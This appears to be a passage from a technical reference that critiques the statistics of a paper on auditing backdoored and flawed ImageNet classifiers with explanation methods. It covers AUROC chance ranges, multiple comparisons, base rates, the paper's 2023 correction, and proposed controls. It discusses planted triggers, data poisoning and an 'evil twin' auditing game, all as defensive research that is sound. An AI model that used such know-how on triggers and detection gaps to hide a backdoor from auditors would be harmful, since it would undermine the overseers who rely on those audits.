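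The same reasoning works for larger samples. Let $N = p + q$. If the method is useless, the ranks of the unusual photographs are a random draw of $p$ numbers from 1 to $N$. These $N$ numbers have a variance of $(N^2-1)/12$, and the sum of $p$ of them, drawn without replacement, has the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = p\cdot\frac{N^2-1}{12}\cdot\frac{N-p}{N-1} = \frac{pq(p+q+1)}{12}.$$

Subtracting a constant from $R$ doesn't change the variance, so this is also the variance of $U$, and it agrees with the formula in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *U test*. AUROC is $U$ divided by $pq$, which divides the variance by $(pq)^2$:

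$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{AUROC}) = \frac{p+q+1}{12pq}.$$

For 40 photographs of each kind, the variance is 81/19,200, or 0.0042, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.065. AUROC closely follows a bell curve at this sample size, so 95 percent of useless methods score within 1.96 standard deviations of 0.5, or between 0.37 and 0.63.

*Auditing Visualizations* gives a narrower range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the same 40 photographs of each kind, also as a 95 percent interval.

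| | Published range | Range from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Share of chance results that fall inside | about 88% | 95% |
| Photographs of each kind for which it would be the 95% range | about 65 | 40 |
| Expected number outside if all 154 published values were due to chance | 19 | 8 |

The difference has little effect on the paper's conclusions. Denain and Steinhardt report that 54 percent of their values lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Going by the rounded values in the paper, about 57 percent are indistinguishable from chance under the wider range. The correction makes the methods look slightly worse, which supports the paper's conclusions. It matters more to someone who would take a single value of 0.61 or 0.62 as a small success.

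A value inside the chance range doesn't prove that the method is useless, however, because a test with 40 photographs of each kind is too small to find weak localisation reliably. If a method's true AUROC (the value it would have with unlimited photographs) is 0.60, the test gives a result inside the chance range about two times in three.

### How precise is a measured 0.70?

The formula above applies only to useless methods. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) explains the difficulty with the others. In the chance case, the distribution of AUROC doesn't depend on how the scores themselves are distributed, but away from 0.5 it does. Hanley and McNeil give the general formula. For a true area $\theta$,

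$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (p-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (q-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{pq}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random unusual photographs both score higher than one random normal one, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random unusual photograph scores higher than both of two random normal ones. The formula includes them because the pairs are not independent. For example, a normal photograph that scores higher than every unusual one is ranked wrongly in all 40 of its pairs.

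Before an experiment nobody knows $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, so Hanley and McNeil propose approximating them by

$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta},$$

which are exact if the scores follow exponential distributions. At $\theta = 0.5$ both equal 1/3 and the general formula reduces to the one for chance. At $\theta = 0.70$, $Q_1$ is 0.538 and $Q_2$ is 0.576. With 40 photographs of each kind the variance is then 0.0034 and the standard error 0.058. A measured AUROC of 0.70 is therefore compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.81.

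Cortes and Mohri object to the exponential assumption because they found that real data often violate it. Their own intervals start from a classifier's error rate, which a localisation test lacks because it sets no threshold. They also quote an upper limit on the variance for any continuous distribution of scores, $\theta(1-\theta)/\min(p,q)$, but consider it too loose to be very useful. For a measured AUROC of 0.70, it gives a range of 0.56 to 0.84. Even this cautious range excludes 0.5, so a single value of 0.70 is good evidence that a method does better than chance, though it gives little indication of how much better.

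Denain and Steinhardt count an AUROC above 0.7 as acceptable, following a textbook on logistic regression. With 40 photographs of each kind, a method with a true AUROC of 0.65 would pass about one time in five, and a method with a true AUROC of 0.75 would fail almost as often. Results of 0.69 and 0.72 are therefore practically the same, even though only the second is above the threshold.

Small gaps between methods are no more reliable. Suppose one method gets 0.70 and another 0.75 on separate sets of photographs. The standard error of the difference is about 0.08, so the gap would have to be about 0.16 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a study needs 652 normal and 652 abnormal cases for each curve to have an 80 percent chance of telling 0.70 from 0.75. With 37 of each, it can tell 0.70 only from about 0.90.

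These figures are too pessimistic if the methods score the same photographs. Some photographs are hard for every method, so the errors tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel in the difference between the two AUROCs. Hanley and McNeil worked out the correction in a sequel, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983). If the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.5, a gap of about 0.11 would be enough. A reader can't apply the correction to the published averages, because it requires the scores of the individual photographs.

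All of these ranges account only for the random choice of photographs. The AUROC would also change if someone planted the same backdoor in a second network with a different random seed, and testing more photographs wouldn't account for that variation.

### A hundred and fifty-four values at once

*Auditing Visualizations* reports 154 AUROC values in one table, one for each combination of 14 anomalous models and 11 explanation methods, counting each of the seven Caricature layers as a separate method. If none of the methods could localise anything, about eight values would fall outside the range from 0.37 to 0.63 by chance, and about four of those would be high enough to look like successes. Anyone who picks out the highest values and explains why each method suits that anomaly will therefore sometimes be explaining a chance result.

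The pass mark of 0.7 protects fairly well against chance results. A useless method exceeds it about once in a thousand tries, so if every method were useless, we would expect only 0.16 such results in the whole table. Nearly a third of the published values are above 0.7, and chance can explain only a tiny part of them. A reader who wants at most a 5 percent risk of any false alarm among the 154 values could treat scores between about 0.27 and 0.73 as consistent with chance.

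The lowest value in the table is 0.28, for Caricatures of an early layer and the model trained on blurred faces. Denain and Steinhardt were surprised by it because they saw no reason for a result worse than random. In a single test, chance produces a value this far from 0.5 only about 7 times in 10,000, but among 154 independent chance values, at least one would be this extreme about one time in ten. Luck is therefore a possible explanation, though not a very likely one. The values are not really independent, since all 11 rows for a given model concern the same network. This doesn't change the expected number of lucky results, but it makes them more likely to cluster, which is easily mistaken for a pattern.

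### What the area leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the top score in the small example were 14 instead of 1.4, the area would still be 7/9. This is convenient for comparing methods whose anomaly scores have very different spreads. It also stops a single extreme score from dominating the result.

But the size of the gap between normal and unusual scores matters to anyone using them. Suppose one method scores all normal photographs close to 1 and all unusual ones close to 5. With another, the highest normal score is 1.20 and the lowest unusual score is 1.21. Both methods have an AUROC of exactly 1, but in a collection of a million photographs, the first would probably still separate the two kinds and the second almost certainly wouldn't.

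AUROC also doesn't provide a threshold. The highest-scoring reference model sets the threshold in the detection test, but nothing sets one in the localisation test, so an auditor who gets a score of 1.3 for a photograph can't tell from the AUROC whether to worry. It averages over all possible thresholds, including ones nobody would use because they flag 80 percent of the normal photographs.

A score can carry useful information even when its AUROC is exactly 0.5. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) points out that the Mann–Whitney test detects departures from an AUROC of 0.5, although textbooks often describe it as a test of whether two distributions differ at all. Suppose a trigger makes half of the heat maps highly abnormal, with scores around 3, and the other half unusually uniform across networks, with scores around 0.5. If all normal photographs score near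 1, half of the pairs are ranked correctly and AUROC is 0.5, even though every photograph at the top of the ranking contains the trigger.

### When unusual inputs are rare

Half of the photographs in the localisation test are unusual. In a real collection the share might be one in 10,000, or an attacker might use the trigger only once. The share strongly affects how useful an alarm is, but it doesn't affect AUROC, which compares one random unusual photograph with one random normal one, however many there are of each.

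Suppose a method, at some threshold, catches 90 percent of unusual photographs and flags 5 percent of normal ones. If the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.98, which is excellent. In a million photographs, 100 of them unusual, the method would catch 90 of the unusual ones and also flag 49,995 of the 999,900 normal ones. Only 90 of its 50,085 alarms, or about 0.2 percent, would be correct.

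In general, if $\pi$ is the share of unusual inputs, $T$ the true-positive rate and $F$ the false-positive rate, the precision, or share of alarms that are correct, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

| Share of unusual photographs | Precision at $T$ = 90% and $F$ = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in the localisation test | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

If one photograph in 10,000 is unusual, the method could flag only about 9 in every 100,000 normal photographs for half of its alarms to be correct. A test with 40 normal photographs can't show whether a method has a false-positive rate that low. Even with an AUROC of 1, a tester who sets the threshold at the highest of the 40 normal scores has to allow for a false-positive rate of 1 in 41, by the same argument that gave 1 in 13 for the detection test. At that rate, the precision would be about 0.4 percent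 even if the method caught every unusual photograph.

A method with low precision can still be useful. In the example, it reduces a million photographs to about 50,000, and unusual ones are 18 times as common in that smaller set as before. A second check that takes more work per photograph might then be practical. But a person who looked through the alarms one by one would see more than 500 false ones for each real one, and would probably give up before finding one.

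Hanley and McNeil acknowledged this limit, noting that the area weights the two kinds of error equally and does not account for the real mix of healthy and diseased patients or the seriousness of each mistake. They considered this an advantage because it separates how well an imaging technique can discriminate from decisions about how to use it. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025) likewise call the area a suitable measure of the quality of classification algorithms. Their case is good for comparing explanation methods, where no particular collection of photographs is being searched and any share of unusual ones would be arbitrary, but much weaker for an auditor who has a particular collection to search.

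### Measuring the top of the ranking

An auditor with time to inspect 20 photographs cares about which 20 the method ranks first. One suitable measure is precision at 20, the share of those photographs that are unusual. Another is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, for example the share of unusual photographs the method catches if it may flag only 5 percent of the normal ones.

Two methods with the same AUROC can rank the same photographs very differently. For example, method A might score half of the unusual photographs above every normal one and scatter the other half at random among the normal ones. Method B might score half of the normal photographs below every unusual one and scatter the other half at random among the unusual ones.

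| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unusual photographs among the first 20 of 80 | 20 | about 13 |
| Share of unusual photographs caught at a false-positive rate of 5% | about 53% | about 10% |
| Place of the only unusual photograph among 10,000 | first, with a chance of one half | anywhere in the first 5,000 or so |

Method A is far better for finding a rare trigger, but Method B is better for ruling out normal photographs, because it can discard half of them without discarding any unusual ones. Their ROC curves cross, and Hanley and McNeil warn that comparing areas can't reveal such a difference, since two curves that cross may have the same area under them.

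An advantage of the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate over precision is that it doesn't depend on the mix of photographs in the test. A precision of 100 percent among the first 20 is easier to reach when half of the collection is unusual than when almost none of it is. Anyone can use the two rates and the formula above to work out the precision for their own collection.

Both measures use less of the data than AUROC does, so they are noisier. With 40 normal photographs, a false-positive rate of 5 percent means two photographs, so one odd picture among the 40 can move the threshold a long way. If a method catches half of 40 unusual photographs, the 95 percent range for the true share is about 35 to 65 percent, before counting uncertainty about the threshold. AUROC is a sensible choice for a test of this size because it uses all 1,600 pairs.

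A larger test could report both. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 normal photographs, so at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 one would expect five false alarms, which is enough for a rough estimate. An attribution method would need 650,000 heat maps for one anomalous model and the 12 references, though the references' maps could be reused for every other anomalous model. Caricatures of seven layers would take about 2.3 billion optimisation steps. The harder part is finding enough unusual photographs. A tester can paste a trigger onto any number of pictures, but the validation set has only about 50 photographs of each class, so a sample of 40 is close to the limit for a missing class.

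## Localisation results and the choice of unusual inputs

A localisation test needs a set of normal photographs and a set of unusual ones, and the tester has to sort them before running any explanation method. Denain and Steinhardt did this for the 14 models in the subtle families but left out the stark families. A network with a shape bias or adversarial training behaves differently on photographs in general, so it has no obvious set of normal ones.

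For a backdoored network, the unusual photographs have the trigger added. For a network with a spurious cue, they have a class number in the corner. For a network with a missing class, they show members of that class, such as backpacks.

Unusual inputs are hard to choose for the network trained on blurred faces, because faces matter little to most ImageNet classifications. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) supplied the blurred photographs and the records of where the faces are. It also tested how well standard networks, trained on unaltered photographs, classify photographs with hidden faces. Blurring the faces lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses) by about 0.7 percentage points on average, and covering them with coloured patches lowered it by up to 1.5. A random photograph of a person would therefore be a poor choice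 of unusual input. Denain and Steinhardt used photographs of harmonicas that also show a face, because harmonicas are among the classes that their network recognises much less accurately than normal networks do.

### What the methods localised

The table gives the four attribution methods' AUROCs from the corrected version of *Auditing Visualizations*. As before, 0.5 is chance, and a useless method would usually score between 0.37 and 0.63.

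| Family | Models | Unusual photographs | AUROC of the attribution methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 6 | trigger added | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | harmonicas with a face | 0.76 to 0.87 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | class number in the corner | mixed; 0.42 for Integrated Gradients at δ = 1.0 |
| Missing class | 3 | members of the missing class | at most 2 of 12 values above 0.70 |

The attribution methods are close to perfect on backdoors. Even the worst of their 24 values corresponds to ordering about 1,500 of the 1,600 pairs of photographs correctly. These methods and Caricatures nearly always fail on missing classes, where only 2 of their 33 values exceed 0.70, the level Denain and Steinhardt consider acceptable.

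Most Caricature layers are near chance, so the successes in the full table of 154 values are very concentrated. Fewer than a third of the values (at most 51) are above 0.70. Attribution methods on backdoors and blurred faces account for 28 of these, and missing classes account for 2. At most 21 successes remain among the other 93 values, which cover all methods on the spurious cues and Caricatures on backdoors and blurred faces (this reference's own arithmetic).

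### The correction of 2023

Denain and Steinhardt first published different results. In the 2022 version of *Auditing Visualizations*, the attribution methods had AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.70 on backdoors, and photographs with a trigger were the main example of inputs that explanation methods fail to pick out. The 2023 version has a different abstract and describes the backdoor results as "fixed". The AUROCs are now 0.94 to 1.00, the clearest success in the table.

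The change is far too large to be sampling error. With this many photographs, a value of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06, so even the best old value was about four standard errors below the worst new one. The title, with its claim that transparency methods "struggle", stayed the same. Anyone who sees the paper cited for the claim that heat maps can't find photographs with a backdoor trigger should check which version is cited.

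Neither the data record nor the code's instructions give a cause for the error. The instructions for *auditing-vis* explain how to run the localisation scripts and don't mention a correction. The two versions of the data have identical descriptions, but their checksums provide more information. A checksum is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and two files with the same checksum are almost certainly identical.

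| File, judging by its size | Version 1 of the data | Version 2 of the data | Same checksum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the 36 networks | 3.4 GB | 3.4 GB | yes |
| Photographs | 98.4 MB | 98.0 MB | no |
| Explanations, anomaly scores and results | 40.7 GB | 39.9 GB | no |

The 3.4 GB file must contain the weights, since 36 ResNet-50s with about 25.6 million four-byte numbers each come to 3.7 GB before compression. So the networks did not change between the two versions, but the photographs and the results did. The record does not show for certain that version 2 belongs to the correction of May 2023, because both versions are dated 24 June 2022.

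Anyone who downloads about 80 GB could narrow down where the error started. If the photographs for the backdoored networks differ between the versions, the error probably started with the photographs. If the photographs are the same but the heat maps differ, it started when the heat maps were computed. If only the anomaly scores differ, the distances were wrong.

### When the normal photographs are the strange ones

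(Except where a source is named, the arguments in the rest of this section are this reference's own.)

The result for Integrated Gradients at δ = 1.0 surprised Denain and Steinhardt. This network was trained on photographs that all had their class number in the corner, so it should rely on the number more than the other three networks do. Integrated Gradients also detected this network as unusual. Yet the method's AUROC for picking out the photographs with a number is 0.42. That is within the range of chance, so the gap below 0.5 needs no explanation, but it is unclear why the method didn't do much better.

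Consider what the network does with a photograph of a teapot. If the teapot's number is in the corner, the network answers "teapot", and so do the normal networks. If the corner is empty, the network has very little to go on, because it never had to learn what a teapot looks like. It will often give some other label, while the normal networks still answer "teapot". Judged by its answers, the network behaves normally on the supposedly unusual photograph and strangely on the supposedly normal one. (If the number in the corner belongs to a different class, the network errs on both photographs, and then neither pile is normal.)

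A small calculation shows how badly this can distort an AUROC. Suppose a method does nothing but flag each photograph on which the network behaves strangely. If it flags a share $T$ of the unusual pile and a share $F$ of the normal pile, then counting pairs, with ties as half, gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + T - F}{2}.$$

If the network at δ = 1.0 disagrees with normal networks on 90 percent of the clean photographs but on only 25 percent of those with the correct number, the AUROC is (1 + 0.25 − 0.90)/2, or about 0.18. This method would score far below the 0.5 expected from chance, even though it would describe the network's behaviour perfectly.

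There is a reason for heat maps to be unusual on both sets of photographs. On a photograph with a number, the map may highlight the corner, which normal networks don't rely on. On a clean photograph, the map is an explanation of a wrong label. If these two effects were about the same size, the AUROC would be near 0.5.

There is some experimental support for this. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, planted a cue in one class of a set of simple computer-generated shapes. They trained 100 networks on data with the cue and 100 on data without it. Then they trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. An accuracy of 0.5 is chance. For heat maps, the results were:

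| Cue | Affected class, no cue | Other classes, no cue | Affected class, with cue | Other classes, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Stripe | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Clean images of the affected class were almost as good as images with the cue at revealing that a network had learned the cue. When the cue was noise, clean images of that class worked much better than noisy images of the other classes. This makes sense if a network has learned that circles are noisy, because a clean circle will then confuse it.

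At δ = 1.0 every ImageNet class has its own number, so every clean photograph belongs to an affected class. Cardozo and colleagues used much simpler images and a trained classifier instead of LPIPS, so their experiment can't confirm the explanation for the 0.42. But it does show that a missing cue can be as informative as one that is present.

The opposite problem could arise at δ = 0.1, where nine out of ten training photographs had no number. This network had to learn what objects look like, and it may have learned to ignore the number. If so, photographs with a number are not unusual inputs, and an AUROC of 0.5 would be the correct result.

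A check on the network's outputs would settle this. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use one called the spurious score in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They add the cue to images that the network doesn't already assign to the class the cue stands for, and measure how often the network switches to that class. They count a network as relying on the cue if it switches more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it switches less than 10 percent of the time for every cue and class tested. A similar test for Denain and Steinhardt's networks would print the wrong number on a photograph and check whether the network's answer matches the number or the object. Networks that follow the number perhaps half of the time are the hardest to score fairly, because the unusual pile contains many photographs that they handle normally.

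### Is the heat map unusual, or only the label?

As in the detection test, each heat map explains the class that the network predicts, which makes the excellent results on backdoors harder to interpret. Given a photograph of a dog with the trigger, the backdoored network predicts "goldfish", and its heat map shows the evidence for a goldfish. The reference networks predict "dog" for the same photograph, so their heat maps show the evidence for a dog. Without the trigger, all the heat maps show the evidence for a dog. The anomaly score could therefore be higher for photographs with the trigger even if the method revealed nothing about the network except its prediction.

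The results for Caricatures fit this suspicion. Caricatures involve no predicted class, and their results are near chance at most layers. However, they differ from heat maps in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

The tests with missing classes show that a changed label does not always make a heat map unusual enough to notice. A network trained without backpacks, for example, gives them some other label, while normal networks usually recognise them. The labels therefore differ on most of the unusual photographs, but the methods still fail.

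One likely reason is that the new label is often close to the old one. If the network mistakes a Welsh springer spaniel for another spaniel, its map should still highlight the ears and the coat. "Goldfish" is a much stranger label for a photograph of a dog, and hardly anything in the image except the trigger supports it.

The original Grad-CAM paper showed that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation produces pictures for "cat" and "dog" that look nearly identical. Changing the label alone should therefore have little effect on these pictures, yet this method also reaches an AUROC of at least 0.94 on every backdoored network. The pictures may reflect the trigger's effect on the network. But AUROC depends only on order, so even a small difference would produce a high score if it appeared consistently.

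An experiment on a normal network, with no backdoor, could separate the two explanations without any new training. On dog photographs with the trigger, the attribution method would explain "goldfish" instead of the predicted class. On photographs without the trigger, it would explain the predicted class as usual. Apart from the trigger itself, only the choice of class would differ between the two sets. If the AUROC is also around 0.95, the choice of class is enough to explain the published results on backdoors.

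An auditor could also hold the class fixed, so that every heat map of a given photograph explains the same class. Adebayo and colleagues recommend something similar for confirming that a network relies on a visible cue, which is to compute the attribution for the class that the cue stands for, on inputs that contain the cue. An auditor who is still searching for the trigger doesn't know that class, but could explain whichever class the suspect network predicts, and use the same class for the reference networks. However, normal networks may not consistently associate the same parts of a dog photograph with the goldfish class, so their maps could vary a lot, and the larger denominator would lower the anomaly scores.

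### What a comparison of labels would find

Some of these faults may be detectable from the networks' labels alone, without an explanation method. *Neural Cleanse*, a paper on finding and removing backdoors, defines a backdoor by its effect on the outputs. Anyone with 12 normal networks can look for that effect directly by running them and the suspect network on the same photograph. The number of normal networks that disagree with the suspect network's label can serve as an anomaly score.

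*Auditing Visualizations* gives no figures for such an output-only baseline, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the trigger works on 99 percent of photographs, and the backdoored network disagrees with all 12 normal networks on 5 percent of ordinary ones. Nearly every triggered photograph then has the maximum count of 12, which an ordinary photograph can at best tie. The resulting AUROC is about 0.97, in the middle of the attribution methods' range.

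For missing classes, the baseline would probably beat the explanation methods. If most normal networks agree on the correct class for 80 percent of the photographs in the missing class, and the suspect network differs from the majority on 20 percent of other photographs, then flagging every difference scores (1 + 0.80 − 0.20)/2, or 0.80. Of the 33 published values, 31 are no higher than 0.70. The 80 and 20 percent rates are guesses, but the baseline scores above 0.70 whenever the first rate exceeds the second by more than 40 percentage points.

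For blurred faces, this simple flag would match the attribution methods' 0.76 to 0.87 only if the network differed from the majority on 72 to 94 percent of the harmonica photographs, again assuming 20 percent on the others. A network that merely had blurred faces in its training data may not differ that often. If it doesn't, the heat maps contain information that the labels don't, and blurred faces are better evidence for attribution methods than the backdoors are, despite the lower scores, although this evidence comes from a single network.

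In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some conditions included explanations, while an output-only control showed just the model's predictions. When participants had not been told about possible cues, none of the explanation methods effectively helped them notice that a model relied on one. This was a detection test because participants judged whole models, but a ranking of inputs needs the same control.

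Redefining the unusual pile by behaviour would fix the test at δ = 1.0, where the clean photographs would move to the unusual pile. The baseline would still be needed, because if "behaves unusually" means "gives a different label from normal networks", then comparing labels is a perfect localisation method by definition, and no heat map can improve on it.

An explanation can add information when a network gives a normal answer for an abnormal reason. For example, every network answers "teapot" for the teapot with its correct number in the corner, but one of them may have read the answer off the number. Comparing labels would not reveal this, but a good heat map should highlight the corner. A tester could focus on such cases by keeping only the photographs in both piles on which the suspect network agrees with the normal ones, then recomputing the AUROC. This would leave hardly any triggered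 photographs for backdoors, but it should leave plenty of photographs for spurious cues. The mixed results on spurious cues give some reason to doubt that current scores would stay as high under this test.

The explanation might also help after the inputs have been found. Counting disagreeing networks can pick out the photograph of the dog labelled "goldfish", but it can't do trigger highlighting, which here means identifying the yellow square as the cause of the label.

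### A normal network on the same eighty photographs

All 154 published AUROCs are for anomalous networks. A normal network's AUROC on the same 80 photographs would be a useful comparison, since a normal network has no fault to localise and should score about 0.5. If it scored 0.75 on harmonicas with faces, a score of 0.76 for the network trained on blurred faces would be very weak evidence of localisation.

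This control is worth running because Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods are prone to false alarms, in which a network seems to rely on a cue that it ignores. Their False Alarm Measure compares a normal network's explanations of images that contain the cue with those of a network that relies on it. If the two are similar, an observer may wrongly conclude that the normal network relies on the cue too. In one of their tasks, the cue was a hospital tag on X-rays of hands, so a false alarm would be a heat map that highlights the tag when the network ignores it.

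The anomaly score protects against the simplest version of this problem. It compares each network with the references on the same photograph, so if every network's heat map lights up on the yellow square, that common reaction cancels out. The variation between normal networks remains. One of them may happen to treat spaniels a little oddly, which would raise its scores on all 40 spaniel photographs together.

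The usual chance range for AUROC does not account for such shifts, because it assumes the 80 photographs are independent draws. Suppose scores follow bell curves, and a normal network's scores on the unusual pile shift together by a random amount whose standard deviation is half that of the scores across photographs. Even with unlimited photographs, 95 percent of normal networks would then have AUROCs between about 0.24 and 0.76, and about 7 percent would exceed 0.70. About one in 20 would score 0.28 or lower, so that value for an early Caricature layer on the network trained on blurred faces would no longer be remarkable.

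The size of the shift in this example is invented, and only the control can measure the real one. The example still shows which results such a shift could explain. A value of 0.94 would require a shift more than four times the typical one, so a shift would be very unlikely to explain the backdoor results, whatever their cause. A value of 0.76 would occur in about one in 40 normal networks, and values between 0.60 and 0.70 would be common.

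The control would take little extra computation, because the 12 reference networks can take turns as the suspect. For each photograph, the tester scores one reference against the other 11 and repeats this for all 12. These scores use the same 66 distances as the denominator of the anomaly score, so the tester doesn't need to compute new heat maps. This gives 12 AUROCs from normal networks for every pile of photographs, and a method would pass only if its AUROC for the real suspect were higher than all 12. As in the detection test, a thirteenth normal network would pass by luck about 1 time in 13.

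A clean network that shares the suspect's training recipe would be an even better control. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, built such pairs for an auditing game. One team trained two similar models, one only on harmless data and the other on data that also contained a hidden harmful behaviour. The two performed almost equally well on the harmless data. Another team, with little or no information about the behaviour, had to identify the compromised model. For localisation, the tester would score both twins on the same 80 photographs. If the clean twin also had a high AUROC, the planted behaviour could not be the reason for that twin's score.

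## Why a method can pass one test and fail the other

The two tests often disagree. Integrated Gradients detected only one of the six backdoored networks, yet it separated photographs with a trigger from clean ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99. Every combination of passing and failing occurs somewhere in the results of *Auditing Visualizations*. (Arguments and calculations below that name no source are this reference's own.)

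| | Localises | Does not localise |
|---|---|---|
| Detects | Guided Backpropagation on backdoors: 4 of 6 networks, AUROC at least 0.94 | Caricatures of layer (3,2,2) on backdoors: 5 of 6 networks, AUROC 0.50 to 0.56 |
| Does not detect | Integrated Gradients on backdoors: 1 of 6 networks, AUROC 0.94 to 0.99. Caricatures of layer (4,2,3) on backdoors: 0 of 6, AUROC 0.69 to 0.93. Attribution methods on blurred faces: 0 of 1, AUROC 0.76 to 0.87 | All five methods on missing classes: 0 of 3 networks, 31 of 33 AUROCs no higher than 0.70 |

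### The same method at two layers

The two Caricature entries make the cleanest comparison because they use the same networks, optimiser and distance, and differ only in the layer. Layer (3,2,2) is in the third of a ResNet-50's four stages, and layer (4,2,3) is in the last, close to the output. Caricatures of the earlier layer reveal that a network has a backdoor but not which photographs set it off, while those of the later layer reveal which photographs set it off but not that the network has a backdoor.

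The difference between the layers is probably not due to chance. If both layers were equally sensitive, a split of five detections to none in this direction would occur less than one time in 100. That figure overstates the evidence, because this pair shows the clearest contrast of the 21 possible pairs of layers. But the AUROCs also suggest a real difference. All six values for the earlier layer lie inside the chance range of 0.37 to 0.63, and all six for the later layer lie above it. Denain and Steinhardt also found the contrast when they measured distances with VGG or SqueezeNet instead of AlexNet.

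The position of the layers may explain this. Very little processing remains after the last stage, so if the network labels a dog "goldfish", the activations there must already favour that label. The Caricature of a dog with a yellow square should then look quite unlike those from normal networks. For a clean photograph, the backdoored network nearly always gives the usual label, and its late activations can be close to normal.

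In the third stage, the network is still building the features it will use to choose a label. Training on photographs with a trigger may have slightly changed many of these features, which would affect every Caricature. The square covers only a small part of the photograph, so it may add little to the difference at this stage.

If this is right, the later layer's success has the same weakness as the heat maps' success on backdoors. It may largely reflect the changed label, which comparing outputs would also reveal.

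### A small shift everywhere or a large one on a few photographs

A simple model of the anomaly scores makes the disagreement less mysterious. Write the score of photograph $x$ as

$$A(x) = 1 + a + b\,u(x) + \varepsilon ,$$

where $u(x)$ is 1 for an unusual photograph and 0 for a normal one. The number $a$ is a shift that affects every photograph, $b$ is the extra amount on unusual ones, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation between photographs, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a share $\pi$ of the photographs is unusual, then

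$$\text{average score} = 1 + a + \pi b, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

The AUROC doesn't depend on $a$. If a backdoor raised every score from 1.0 to 1.3, with or without a trigger in the photograph, the average would rise enough for detection. But the order of the photographs would stay the same, so the AUROC would be 0.5. Layer (3,2,2) comes close to this case. Its highest AUROC, 0.56, corresponds to a $b$ of only about $0.2\sigma$.

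Conversely, $b$ hardly affects the average when unusual photographs are rare. If 1 photograph in 1,000 scores 3 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 3 = 1.002. The test would flag this network only if the references agreed with each other to within about 0.2 percent, even though the network's AUROC is 1.

A random sample will usually miss the unusual photographs, since 50 random ImageNet photographs include one from a given class only about 5 percent of the time. Even when one is included, its score of 3 raises the average to just 1.04. A larger random sample doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the true average, which is 1.002. For the backdoored networks, $\pi$ is zero because none of the 50 photographs contains a trigger, so no value of $b$ can affect the detection test.

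Dilution can explain why the attribution methods missed the network trained on blurred faces but ranked harmonica photographs with faces fairly well. It doesn't explain the results for missing classes. Scores were hardly higher even on photographs of the missing class, so a larger share of backpack photographs in the detection sample would have helped very little.

### Should a clean photograph reveal a backdoor?

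A serious objection to the detection test is that it counts a missed backdoor against an explanation method even when the method's explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network does with the input. If a backdoored network processes a clean photograph of a dog just as a normal network does, a faithful explanation should look normal, and an odd-looking one would be wrong.

Cardozo and colleagues quantified this by constructing ideal heat maps instead of running a real method. The maps were for imaginary networks that told hearts from ovals, some of which relied on a stripe that appeared with one of the two shapes. For a network that relied on the stripe, the map highlighted the stripe. If the image showed the shape associated with the stripe but the stripe was missing, the map highlighted the empty place where it would have been. On images of the other shape without the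 stripe, the map highlighted the shape, as it did for a normal network.

On three of the four kinds of image, a classifier trained on these ideal maps had an accuracy of 0.90 to 0.96 in recognising the networks that relied on the stripe. On clean images of the other shape, its accuracy was 0.49, which is chance level. More data could not have improved this, because on those images the networks that relied on the stripe and those that did not had the same maps by construction.

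The objection is especially strong for Integrated Gradients, which depends only on a network's outputs. For a clean photograph of a dog, the method uses faded copies of the photograph, none of which contains a yellow square. If two networks give the same outputs on these copies and on slightly altered versions of them, their heat maps are identical, even if one network would output "goldfish" if the square were added.

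One reply is that the network may not process clean photographs normally, even when its answers are normal, because training it on a planted fault may change its internals everywhere. Another is that a buyer needs a warning before the trigger appears, so a method that can't provide one is of little use to them, however faithful it is.

The first reply has some support in the detection results. Caricatures of layer (3,2,2) flagged five of the six backdoored networks on clean photographs, so the internals of those five probably differed from normal. Integrated Gradients missed at least four of the five. But Denain and Steinhardt poisoned 30 to 50 percent of the training data for half of the backdoored networks, and such heavy poisoning could change a network far more than a careful attacker would. Heavy poisoning can't be the whole explanation, because only three networks were heavily poisoned,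 so at least two of the five flagged networks were not. All six may still show side effects of the training rather than traces of the rule itself.

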